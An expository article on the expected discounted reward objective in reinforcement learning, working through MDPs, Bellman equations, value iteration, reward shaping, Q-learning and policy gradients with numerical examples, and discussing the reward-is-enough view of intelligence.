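# Expected Discounted Reward as the Objective of Reinforcement Learning and as a Definition of Intelligence

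## An agent, an environment and a stream of rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the system receives a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. Researchers score a way of behaving by the total reward it is expected to produce, usually giving later rewards less weight. They write this score as J(π), where π is the way of behaving.

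In its announcement of the 2024 Turing Award, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) traced the idea of reinforcement learning to a 1950 paper in which Alan Turing proposed teaching machines with rewards and punishments. In the late 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned by playing against itself. Little followed until the early 1980s, when Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton, who shared the award, began to treat learning from reward as one general problem. They built on Markov decision processes, an existing theory of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance, but dropped its assumption that the decision-maker knows in advance how the world will respond.

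### The loop

The agent is the system that receives observations and chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far is the agent's experience, or history.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot observes whether its battery charge is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go back to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Very different tasks fit the same framework, because the steps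 need not be equal stretches of time and an action can be anything from the voltage on a motor to the decision to go to graduate school.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles. The rule concerns control, so the agent may still know a great deal about its environment, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it. The calculation of the reward also belongs to the environment, even when it happens inside the robot's casing or the animal's skull, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left.

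The designer of an agent has to choose its rewards. If a robot in a maze receives a reward of −1 for every step before it gets out, it does best by getting out quickly. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto warn against adding rewards for capturing pieces, because an agent might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. In their view, the designer should use rewards to specify what the agent should achieve and let the agent work out how.

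### States, policies and the Markov decision process

OpenAI's introductory guide, *Key Concepts in RL*, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial description of a state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many different places, each requiring a different move.

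Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by assuming a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the agent sees the state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, when a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving back and forth, the pole's angle alone is not enough, because a pole at five degrees may be falling or on its way back up. The state must also include the pole's angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. When the agent sees less than the full state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, and the agent has to act on its history or a summary of it.

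An MDP specifies the states, the actions, the rewards, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the probability of each starting state. Sutton and Barto leave the can-collecting robot's probabilities as letters. Suppose that a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, and that a search on a low battery drains it completely one time in ten, in which case the robot collects no cans and the reward is −3. Searching on a low battery then earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5 on average, waiting earns 1, and recharging earns 0. Recharging earns the least immediately, but it leaves the robot with a full battery, on which it can search without risk. Comparing only the next rewards leaves out this benefit.

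A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. For example, the robot's policy could be to search when its charge is high and recharge when it is low. A policy could also have the robot toss a coin between waiting and recharging when its charge is low. In an MDP, a policy needs only the present state. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a broader definition, in which the agent's action can depend on its whole history, within the limits of its memory and computing power.

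Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP and its close variants, but nothing comparable for an agent. A policy records what an agent does in each situation, but not how the agent came to do it or how much memory and computation that took. This gap is tolerable for an engineer who wants a robot to fetch cans, but more of a problem for anyone who hopes to define intelligence in the same terms.

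### The return

To compare recharging with searching, one needs a way to combine rewards that arrive at different times. The return, G, does this for a single run:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises has the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, with γ = 0.5, so the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return would be 12.

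Some tasks end on their own, as a game of chess does, and researchers call each run of such a task an episode. Others go on indefinitely, and the plain sum of their rewards may be infinite, as it is when the reward is 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the return in that example is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Keeping the sum finite is one of several reasons for discounting.

The discount can also change which behaviour is best. Imagine a fork where the left path pays 1 at once and ends, while the right path pays 0, then 0, then 2, and ends. The returns are:

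- left: 1
- right: 0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 2 = 2γ²

At γ = 0.9, the right path is worth 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, more than the left path's 1. At γ = 0.5, it is worth only 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so an agent that turns left is acting optimally. The two paths tie when 2γ² = 1, at γ = √0.5, or about 0.71. Choosing γ is part of defining the task, because it can change which path is better even when the rewards stay the same.

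### The expected return

The fork as it stands involves no chance, so each path has one return. Most environments are less obliging, and the same policy can do well on one run and badly on the next. J(π) is the average over all the runs that could happen, each weighted by its probability:

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

The E stands for expected value. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) takes this average over the starting state, the actions (when the policy chooses them partly at random), and the environment's response to each action. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state.

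The fork example can include all three kinds of chance, with γ still at 0.9. Half the runs start at the fork, and the other half start one step along the right path, where the remaining rewards are 0 and then 2. At the fork, the policy turns right with probability 3/4. The final reward on the right path is 2 with probability 4/5 and 0 otherwise. Five different runs are possible.

| Run | Probability | Return | Probability × return |
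|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at the fork, turns left | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Starts at the fork, turns right, gets the 2 | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3 | 1.62 | 0.486 |
| Starts at the fork, turns right, gets nothing | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts along the right path, gets the 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| Starts along the right path, gets nothing | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

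The last column adds up to J(π) = 1.331. No single run has that return.

The agent controls only one of the probabilities in the table, the 0.75. In general, as *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) notes, the agent can improve its policy, but the laws of nature and the particular environment determine how states follow one another. In this example, always turning right raises J to 1.368, and always turning left lowers it to 1.22. Always turning right is therefore the optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. With so few policies, one can compare them directly. Larger problems need the Bellman equations, which relate the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

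In a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, Sutton and Barto explain that an agent whose goal is to maximize reward may never reach the maximum, but it is always trying to increase the reward it receives.

### The objective in current use

Researchers now use the same objective to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the translation. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. The action is the choice of the next token, a word or a piece of one, from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000. The reward typically comes once, at the end, when a judge scores the complete response. If that score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, J(π) is simply the probability of a correct answer, so a model that gets 30% of its problems right has J = 0.3. (In practice developers also constrain the model to stay close to an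 earlier version of itself.)

This version doesn't discount rewards. The guide sets γ = 1 because every response is finite, so the sum is finite without a discount. The length of the responses is a stronger reason. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on average on a 2025 mathematics competition. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward that far away would keep roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of its weight, which is effectively zero.

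When a language model works as an agent, browsing the web or repairing software, Zhang counts a whole turn as one action and describes the environment as only partly observable. In one software-repair set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, again with a single reward at the end. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), on training models to use software tools, includes a discount factor in its formal definition of the problem but omits it from the objective, which is the expected final reward. By contrast, *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares how live mice and artificial agents learn, uses the textbook infinite discounted sum with γ strictly below 1.

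### Three claims about J(π)

It is easy to slide between three claims about this objective, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that training a system to increase J(π), its expected return, makes it better at tasks people care about. ACM's examples include AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, the second phase of ChatGPT's training, and a robot hand that learned in simulation to handle a real Rubik's cube.

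Sutton's reward hypothesis is that anything people mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward.

The boldest claim is that maximising expected discounted reward is what intelligence is, or what produces it. Silver and colleagues defend a version of the second view, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, according to which perception, language, social skill and other abilities arise in the service of maximising reward.

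AlphaGo is good evidence that the objective is useful, but it has little bearing on whether every goal fits the formula, because winning at Go is an especially easy goal to express as a number. Silver and colleagues warn readers not to confuse their hypothesis with Sutton's. Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals rewards can represent, while theirs is about which abilities an agent would acquire in pursuing any one of those goals.

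Getting from a claim about goals to one about intelligence requires a further premise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that the reward hypothesis becomes far more consequential for someone who also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together, the two would imply that success at reinforcement learning is enough for success at building AI. Someone who rejects McCarthy's definition can accept that every goal is a sum of rewards and still deny that conclusion, and an engineer can train on J(π) without believing either. The following sections discuss training, then goals, then intelligence.

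## How the objective singles out a best policy

J(π) scores a whole policy, but an agent has to pick one action at a time. One could list every policy and compare the scores, as with the fork, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 states and 2 actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, deterministic policies (policies that never choose at random). In the 1950s, Richard Bellman found a way to avoid listing them all. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes the core idea as the simple observation that an optimal solution must consist of optimal parts.

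In a simple example, an agent's world has two rooms, A and B. In A, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays and 0 for moving to B. In B, it can only stay, and it gets a reward of 2 per step. The process never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent in A has to decide whether to give up a reward of 1 now to get 2 per step later.

### The value of a state and the value of an action

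The value of a state under a policy, Vπ(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The value function gives this number for every state. In room B, the agent collects 2 at every step, so the value is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 under any policy. In room A, the value depends on the policy. An agent that always stays gets 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and one that moves at once gets 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

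J(π) is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of starting in each state. If the agent is equally likely to start in either room, J is 15 for the policy that stays in A and 19 for the policy that moves.

The value of an action, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards. Suppose π moves from A to B. Moving at once has a value of 18, while staying for one step and then moving has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. Delaying by one step lowers the expected return by 0.8.

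An improvement to a policy can raise a state's value without raising J. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which the agent earns nothing unless it picks the right action in its starting state and again in another state. If a policy is wrong in both states, correcting either choice alone leaves J at 0. But correcting the later choice raises the value of the later state, which gives the agent a reason to go there.

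### The Bellman equations

The return has a convenient structure. Taking γ out of every term after the first gives

G = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …)

and the part in brackets is simply the return from the next state onwards. Taking expected values on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = E[R₁ + γVπ(S₁)]

Here S₁ is the next state. There is one such equation for each state. For example, suppose the agent in A tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move. Then

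Vπ(A) = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × Vπ(A)) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 20) = 9.5 + 0.45 × Vπ(A)

so Vπ(A) = 9.5/0.55, or about 17.27. Nobody has to add up an infinite series or list the possible runs.

To find the best policy, replace the policy's choice with the best choice. Write V∗(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s. An agent that will act as well as possible from the next step onwards only has to choose its present action well, which gives the Bellman optimality equation:

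V∗(s) = the maximum over actions a of E[R₁ + γV∗(S₁)]

For the two rooms:

- V∗(B) = 2 + 0.9 × V∗(B), so V∗(B) = 20
- V∗(A) = the larger of 1 + 0.9 × V∗(A) (stay) and 0.9 × V∗(B) (move), so V∗(A) = 18

With V∗(A) = 18, staying is worth 17.2 and moving is worth 18, so the numbers are consistent.

The Bellman optimality equation can also be used to test whether a policy is optimal. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) includes a proof that a deterministic policy that depends only on the present state is optimal exactly when its values satisfy the equation. The policy of always staying has a value of 10 in A and 20 in the other state. In A, the right-hand side of the equation is the larger of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and 0.9 × 20 = 18. The right-hand side is therefore 18 while the left-hand side is 10, so the policy is not optimal.

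### Why a discount gives exactly one solution

The Bellman optimality equation defines V∗ in terms of itself, and a circular definition can fail to determine a single value. Without a discount, the equation for room B would be V∗(B) = 2 + V∗(B), which has no finite solution. If the reward for staying in B were 0, the equation would become V∗(B) = V∗(B), which every number satisfies.

A discount below 1 rules out both problems. To see why, we can treat the right-hand side as an update that turns any guess at the values into a new guess. For example, the guesses (0, 0) and (10, 30) for rooms A and B differ by at most 30 in either room. The update turns them into (1, 2) and (27, 29), which differ by at most 27, or 0.9 × 30.

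The same shrinkage happens in every finite discounted MDP. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. For a given action, each update computes a total, which is the expected reward plus γ times the average guess for the next state. The expected reward is the same in both totals, so they differ only in the second term, by at most γd. Since this holds for every action, the highest totals also differ by at most γd. An update that shrinks gaps by a fixed factor below 1 is called a contraction.

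There therefore cannot be two different solutions. The update would leave both unchanged, so the gap between them would stay the same, but the update must also shrink the gap to at most 0.9 of its size. Both can be true only if the gap is zero. Banach's fixed-point theorem also guarantees that a solution exists and that repeated updates approach it from any starting guess.

### Value iteration

The theorem also gives a way to calculate the values, called value iteration, which starts with every value at zero and updates them repeatedly. Each round of updates is called a sweep. The last column below shows the larger of the two rooms' errors, compared with the true values of 18 and 20.

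| Sweep | Stay in A | Move to B | Value of A | Value of B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 6.88 | 13.12 |

The preferred action in A changes from stay to move on the third sweep. The value after k sweeps is the best return the agent could get if it had only k steps left. With one or two steps left, there isn't enough time in B to make up for the step that gives no reward, but with three steps there is.

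In this example, each sweep multiplies the error by exactly 0.9. The policy is right by the third sweep, although the values are still off by more than 14. Getting every value to within 0.01 takes 73 sweeps. With γ = 0.99, where the true values are 198 and 200, the same accuracy would take 986 sweeps. Grand-Clément notes that the running time of most algorithms for these problems grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so policies for more far-sighted agents take longer to compute.

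In practice, one has to stop updating the values at some point and choose the actions that look best under them. Grand-Clément shows that if every state's value is within ε of its optimal value, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) from any state. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.18.

Policy iteration avoids this approximation. It computes the exact values of a policy, switches to the best action in each state according to those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. If the first policy is "always stay", the two states have values 10 and 20, so moving from the first state (18) is better than staying (10). The new policy has values 18 and 20. Moving is still better under these values, so the method stops with an exact answer.

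### One policy that is best from every state

Every finite discounted MDP has a deterministic policy that depends only on the present state and is best from every starting state. No other policy does better from any state, even if it uses the entire history or chooses actions at random.

Grand-Clément's proof starts with V∗, the only solution of the Bellman optimality equation, without yet assuming that it is the best any policy can do. If a policy picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in that equation, then V∗ also satisfies the policy's own Bellman equation. The policy's equation also has only one solution, so the policy's values are V∗.

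No other policy can do better. If the agent follows another policy for one step and then receives, as a final reward, the V∗ of the state it reaches, its total cannot exceed the V∗ of the starting state, which is the total for the best first action. Repeating the argument shows that the same limit holds after two steps, three steps and so on. As the number of steps grows, discounting shrinks the final reward towards zero, so the total approaches the other policy's own return, which therefore cannot exceed V∗ either. In the two rooms, staying in A for 2 steps before the final reward gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 18 = 16.48. Staying for 20 steps gives about 10.97, close to the 10 from staying for ever.

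Szepesvári's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* call the result somewhat surprising. One might expect trade-offs, with one policy best for agents that start in A and another best for agents that start in B. But an agent's choice in one state places no restriction on its choices elsewhere, and the future depends only on where the agent is now, so there is nothing to trade. (This changes when a neural network with limited capacity has to treat many states alike.)

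Szepesvári also shows why memory gives no advantage. For any policy and any starting state, there is a memoryless policy that spends the same discounted time on each action in each state, and therefore has the same expected return. For example, an agent that stays in A exactly once and then moves needs memory, because it does two different things in the same room. Its discounted time is 1 for staying in A and 0.9 for moving. A memoryless agent that stays with probability 1/1.9, or about 53%, at every step has the same discounted times on average, and both policies are worth 17.2. The probability may depend on the starting state, but that doesn't matter when comparing returns from one start at a time.

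The theorem guarantees a best policy but not a unique one, since many policies can share the optimal values, which are unique. If the reward for staying in A were 1.8, staying and moving would both be worth 18, and the agent could stay for ever, move at once or toss a coin to decide. Szepesvári points out that ties are easy to produce by giving the agent a second button that does the same thing as the first. Because ties are possible, Grand-Clément objects to the phrase "the optimal policy".

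Several policies can also maximize J because J doesn't depend on what a policy does in states the agent never reaches. An agent that always starts in B never reaches A, so J is 20 whatever it would have done there. A policy can therefore be optimal from its usual starting state but poor from others. Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is best from every starting state, and most standard algorithms find such policies.

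Mixing policies that are optimal from only one starting state can produce a bad policy. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent can reach a prize through either of two rooms. Action 1 leads to the first room, and taking it again there leads to the prize. Action 2 works the same way through the second room. Switching actions in either room leads to a dead end. Always taking action 1 succeeds every time, and so does always taking action 2, but an agent that tosses a coin between them at each step succeeds only half the time.

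### What it costs to find an optimal policy

A sweep of value iteration takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 100 states and 2 actions, a sweep takes about 20,000 operations, while comparing policies one by one would require evaluating about 10³⁰ of them.

We can also find V∗ by linear programming, the standard method for minimising a sum subject to linear constraints. For the two rooms, we minimise V(A) + V(B) subject to V(A) ≥ 1 + 0.9 × V(A), V(A) ≥ 0.9 × V(B) and V(B) ≥ 2 + 0.9 × V(B). The smallest values that meet these constraints are V(A) = 18 and V(B) = 20.

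In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The number of arithmetic steps it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however many digits the numbers have. Since every finite discounted MDP is a linear program, this guarantee covers all of them, even when γ is very close to 1. Earlier guarantees were narrower. For example, Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, proved one for any discount factor, but only for deterministic environments. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for a variant of the MDP in which an opponent makes some of the moves.

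Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, find exact solutions faster by reducing the task to the easier problems of evaluating a given policy and finding approximately optimal values.

All these guarantees depend on the number of states, which may be far too large. A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number is impractical. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, note that solving the Bellman equation by repeated updates requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities and fitting the estimates in a computer's memory. Agents that learn from experience usually don't know the rewards and transition probabilities,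 and in large problems a table with an entry for every state won't fit in memory.

### Which changes of reward leave the best policy alone

Designers often adjust rewards to make learning easier, and they need to know when an adjustment changes the task. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank. If every reward in the two rooms doubles, moving from A is worth 36 and always staying is worth 20, so moving is still better. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking, so the best policy becomes the worst.

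The best policy depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose a designer caps every reward at 1, so that B gives the same reward as A. Always staying in A is still worth 10, but moving to B is now worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the delay is no longer worthwhile.

Adding or subtracting a constant is safe when the process never ends. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the two rooms lowers the return of every policy by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so moving is worth 8 and staying 0. In the fork example, however, one path is longer than the other. At γ = 0.9, the right path was worth 1.62 and the left path 1. After the subtraction:

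- left: 1 − 1 = 0
- right: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (2 − 1) = −1.09

Turning left is now the best choice, because the left path incurs the penalty once and the right path three times. If the penalty continued forever after both paths ended, each path would lose a total of 10, and the right path would still be better, at −8.38 compared with −9. A penalty per step, like the one for the robot in the maze, therefore changes the task.

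Extra rewards for progress are more dangerous. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal (account quoted in Klassen, 2016). They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

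The paper itself offers a remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can safely add a reward based on a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for going from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen illustrates this method, called potential-based shaping, with a row of states that has the goal at one end and a reward of −1 for each step. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and the agent can repeat them for ever. If the bonus comes from a potential that rises by 3 per state towards the goal, the shaping also subtracts 3 for the step back. The two steps then earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

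The general proof depends on cancellation. Over a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of 0, because otherwise the shift could depend on how long the run lasted.

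Shaping can still make the best policy much easier to find. In the two rooms, let Φ be 0 in A and 10 in B. Moving to B now gives an immediate reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while staying in A still gives 1. Value iteration from zero picks "move" on the first sweep instead of the third. The value of B falls to 10, but A keeps its value of 18. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as adding Φ to the initial value estimates, so a good potential is a good initial estimate of V∗.

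Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change of reward other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping can, in some environment, lead to a best policy that is worse under the original reward. Many other changes are harmless when more is known about the environment. In the two rooms, for instance, moving remains best as long as the reward for staying in A is below 1.8. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

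According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. That can be a reasonable risk when someone is there to see whether the robot walks.

The guarantee also does not help with a reward that was wrong from the start. If Randløv and Alstrøm had added a potential to their first bicycle reward, any policy that was optimal before, including circling, would have remained optimal.

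## How an agent raises its expected reward from experience

Value iteration can find the best policy for the two rooms because it starts from a full list of rewards and transitions. An agent that has just arrived in room A has no such list, and can only learn that B gives a reward of 2 per step by going there. The agent optimises through experience by acting, observing the rewards that follow, and using them to adjust either its value estimates or its policy, so that J tends to rise.

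### Learning from the next estimate

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains the main idea with the example of a drive home. A commuter leaves the office expecting the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, on reaching the car, the commuter sees rain and expects another 35. Temporal-difference (TD) learning compares each estimate with the next one, rather than waiting to compare the first estimate with the actual total, which turns out to be 43 minutes. The 5 minutes already spent plus the new estimate of 35 make 40, so the first estimate looks 10 minutes too low, and the commuter can correct it before driving off.

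An agent can do the same with rewards. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward R, it changes its estimate of V(s):

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, measured on the one step that happened rather than averaged over all possible steps. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the gap the agent closes. With α = 1/2, the commuter would raise the first estimate from 30 to 35. Large steps are risky because one observation is partly luck. For example, the commuter later gets stuck behind a slow truck, which is little evidence of what traffic will be like tomorrow.

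Q-learning applies this idea to the values of actions, so that the agent can also choose between them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose every estimate for the two rooms starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The target in the table is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

| Step | What happens | Target | New estimate |
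|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in A, gets 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | Q(A, stay) = 0.5 |
| 2 | Moves to B, gets 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | Q(A, move) = 0 |
| 3 | Stays in B, gets 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | Q(B, stay) = 1 |
| 4 | Stays in B, gets 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 | Q(B, stay) = 1.95 |
| 5 | Starts again in A, moves to B, gets 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.95 = 1.755 | Q(A, move) ≈ 0.88 |

After five steps, moving already looks better than staying, although both estimates are still far from the true values of 18 and 17.2.

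On step 2, the agent moved even though its estimates were 0.5 for staying and 0 for moving. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would have stayed. Each further step in A would have brought its estimate for staying closer to 10, so it would never have found room B.

Q-learning converges to the true optimal values, but the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state and to store a separate value for each state-action pair. The step sizes must also meet what the lecture notes *Q-Learning* call the Robbins–Monro condition: their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies down. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify. A common way to keep trying every action is to act at random on, say, 10% of steps. The target uses the best next action, whatever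 the agent does next, so the agent can learn the values of the optimal policy while following a worse one.

### Adjusting the policy directly

The other approach adjusts the policy directly, without a table of values. The policy has adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and the agent changes them in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. J depends on the environment's probabilities, which the agent doesn't have, but the agent can estimate the gradient without them.

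Start by writing J as a sum over all possible runs, where p is the probability of a run and G is its return:

J = Σ p × G

Only p depends on θ, so ∇J = Σ ∇p × G. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇p = p × ∇log p, which gives

∇J = Σ p × G × ∇log p = E[G × ∇log p]

A run's probability is a product of terms from the starting state, the policy and the environment, and the logarithm turns it into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the gradients of the others are zero, which leaves:

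∇J = E[G × Σ ∇log π(a|s)]

The agent can estimate the right-hand side by running its policy and averaging. It makes each action it took more probable, in proportion to the return of that run. Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) say the key to it is a "trivial equality from calculus".

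In the earlier fork example, with γ = 0.9, the return is 1 for turning left and 1.62 for turning right. The agent turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at the starting value θ = 0. There, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for a right turn and −0.5 for a left turn. A run to the right contributes 1.62 × 0.5 = 0.81, and a run to the left contributes 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, so the average is 0.155. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.155, the probability of turning right rises to about 0.54, and J rises from 1.31 to 1.334.

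A single run gives either 0.81 or −0.5, so it is a poor estimate of that average. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this high variance a well-known limitation of REINFORCE. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each return. This leaves the expected update unchanged because the action probabilities always add up to 1. With a baseline of 1.31, a right turn contributes 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.155 and a left turn contributes −0.31 × −0.5 = 0.155. The noise disappears here only because the example is so simple. An action's advantage is its value minus the state's average value, and methods that learn the baseline as a value function are called actor-critic methods.

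One reason to use gradient methods instead of Q-learning is that good value estimates don't guarantee a good policy. The previous section gave a bound on the loss from acting on approximate values, and Baxter and Bartlett (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, first published in 2000, that the loss reaches that bound in some environments. At γ = 0.99, errors of only 0.5 in the values can reduce the return by 99 units. However, gradient methods can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different policy would be much better.

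### The missing discount

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so one can replace the return of the whole run with the value of the action from that step onwards. With t counting steps from the start of the run, the gradient becomes

∇J = E[Σ γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The factor γᵗ appears because J gives less weight to later events in a run. Most implementations leave it out. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them omitted it. Only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission, and two made false statements about the gradient.

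At γ = 0.99, keeping the factor γᵗ would give the 500th step of a run less than 1% of the weight of the first, so the agent would learn almost nothing from most of its data. Omitting the factor avoids this, but the resulting update no longer follows the gradient of J. Nota and Thomas proved that it need not follow the gradient of any other objective either.

In their counterexample, the agent first either continues or quits. If it continues, it can press a button, which pays 1. Let p be the probability of continuing and q the probability of pressing, so J = γpq. Without γᵗ, the slope for p is γq, as it should be, but the slope for q is p instead of γp. If these were the slopes of some objective, then adding them up along any route from one policy to another would give the same total, just as every path up a hill gains the same height. Start near p = 0, q = 0, with γ = 0.9:

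- Raise p to 1, then q to 1: 0 + 1 = 1
- Raise q to 1, then p to 1: 0 + 0.9 = 0.9

Both routes end at the same policy, so no objective fits. (The published proof compares second derivatives, which amounts to the same thing.)

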